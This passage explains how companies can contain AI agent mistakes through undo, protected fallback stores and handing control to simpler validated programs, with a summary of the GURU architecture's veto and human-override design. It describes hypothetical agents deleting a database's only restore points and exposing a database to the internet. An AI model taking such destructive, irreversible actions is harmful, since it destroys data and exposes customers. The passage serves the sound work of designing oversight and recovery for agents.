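An agent can work much faster if a company lets it act and reverses its mistakes afterwards. This works for changes to a document or source code, where the old version is still available, but not for anything that has left the company's control, such as an email or a copy of a customer database.

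The agent may also destroy the means of recovery. In He and Yu's example, it looks for old files to delete from a backup disk that is full and finds a folder called "active". It takes this to mean backups in progress, but the folder contains the only restore points for the live database. The command to delete it is correct, and the agent has permission to run it. Nobody notices the damage until another disk fails and the database cannot be restored.

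Some reversible actions have irreversible consequences. Another of their agents tries to fix a connection problem by opening a database to the whole internet. An administrator can close it in seconds, but can't take back any data a stranger copied in the meantime.

Undoing an action can be harmful even when it works. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour, and an agent corrupts its prices at noon. If the staff notice at three o'clock and restore the whole database to its state at noon, they also erase 600 orders. To keep those orders, they would have to reverse only the agent's changes, which is harder if later orders used the wrong prices.

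Companies can set up a fallback before the agent acts. For example, a "delete" command could move files to a separate store that the agent can't access and keep them there for 30 days. The company could then recover the files even if nobody noticed the mistake immediately. This takes up storage space and is unsuitable for data that the law requires the company to erase at once.

### Handing over to a simpler program

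The last option is to let a simpler program continue the work, as in the original Simplex architecture. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) applies this pattern to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering, spaceflight and similar fields. Learned models propose actions. A rules engine checks each important action against hard limits, such as physical ones, and can veto it. A validated program, such as a physics simulation or an established algorithm for avoiding other aircraft, then makes the decision. People set the limits and can override the system.

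Grosvenor and colleagues argue that language models should not automate important safety decisions, because a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions and its own checks share its blind spots. In GURU, language models translate people's intentions into a formal language and help them review evidence.

Their strongest results are about usefulness. In simulations of air flowing around aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of runs that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. A failed simulation only wastes computing time, so this does not test a fallback in an emergency. They tested the control of aircraft teams only in simulation, and they describe several parts of their reactor control plan as research targets.

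Rejecting a dangerous turn is not enough to keep an aircraft safe, because it continues on its present course, which may be just as dangerous. The algorithm for avoiding other aircraft solves this by supplying an action to take instead. Many office tasks have no such algorithm, though a company can replace an agent that sets delivery routes with last week's fixed routes, and one that adjusts the heating with an ordinary thermostat. The replacement becomes harmful when conditions have changed, for example if a bridge on last week's route has closed.

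An agent negotiating a contract has no validated simple negotiator to fall back on. The company can instead freeze the draft and pass it to an employee, if the employee has time to read it before the offer expires.
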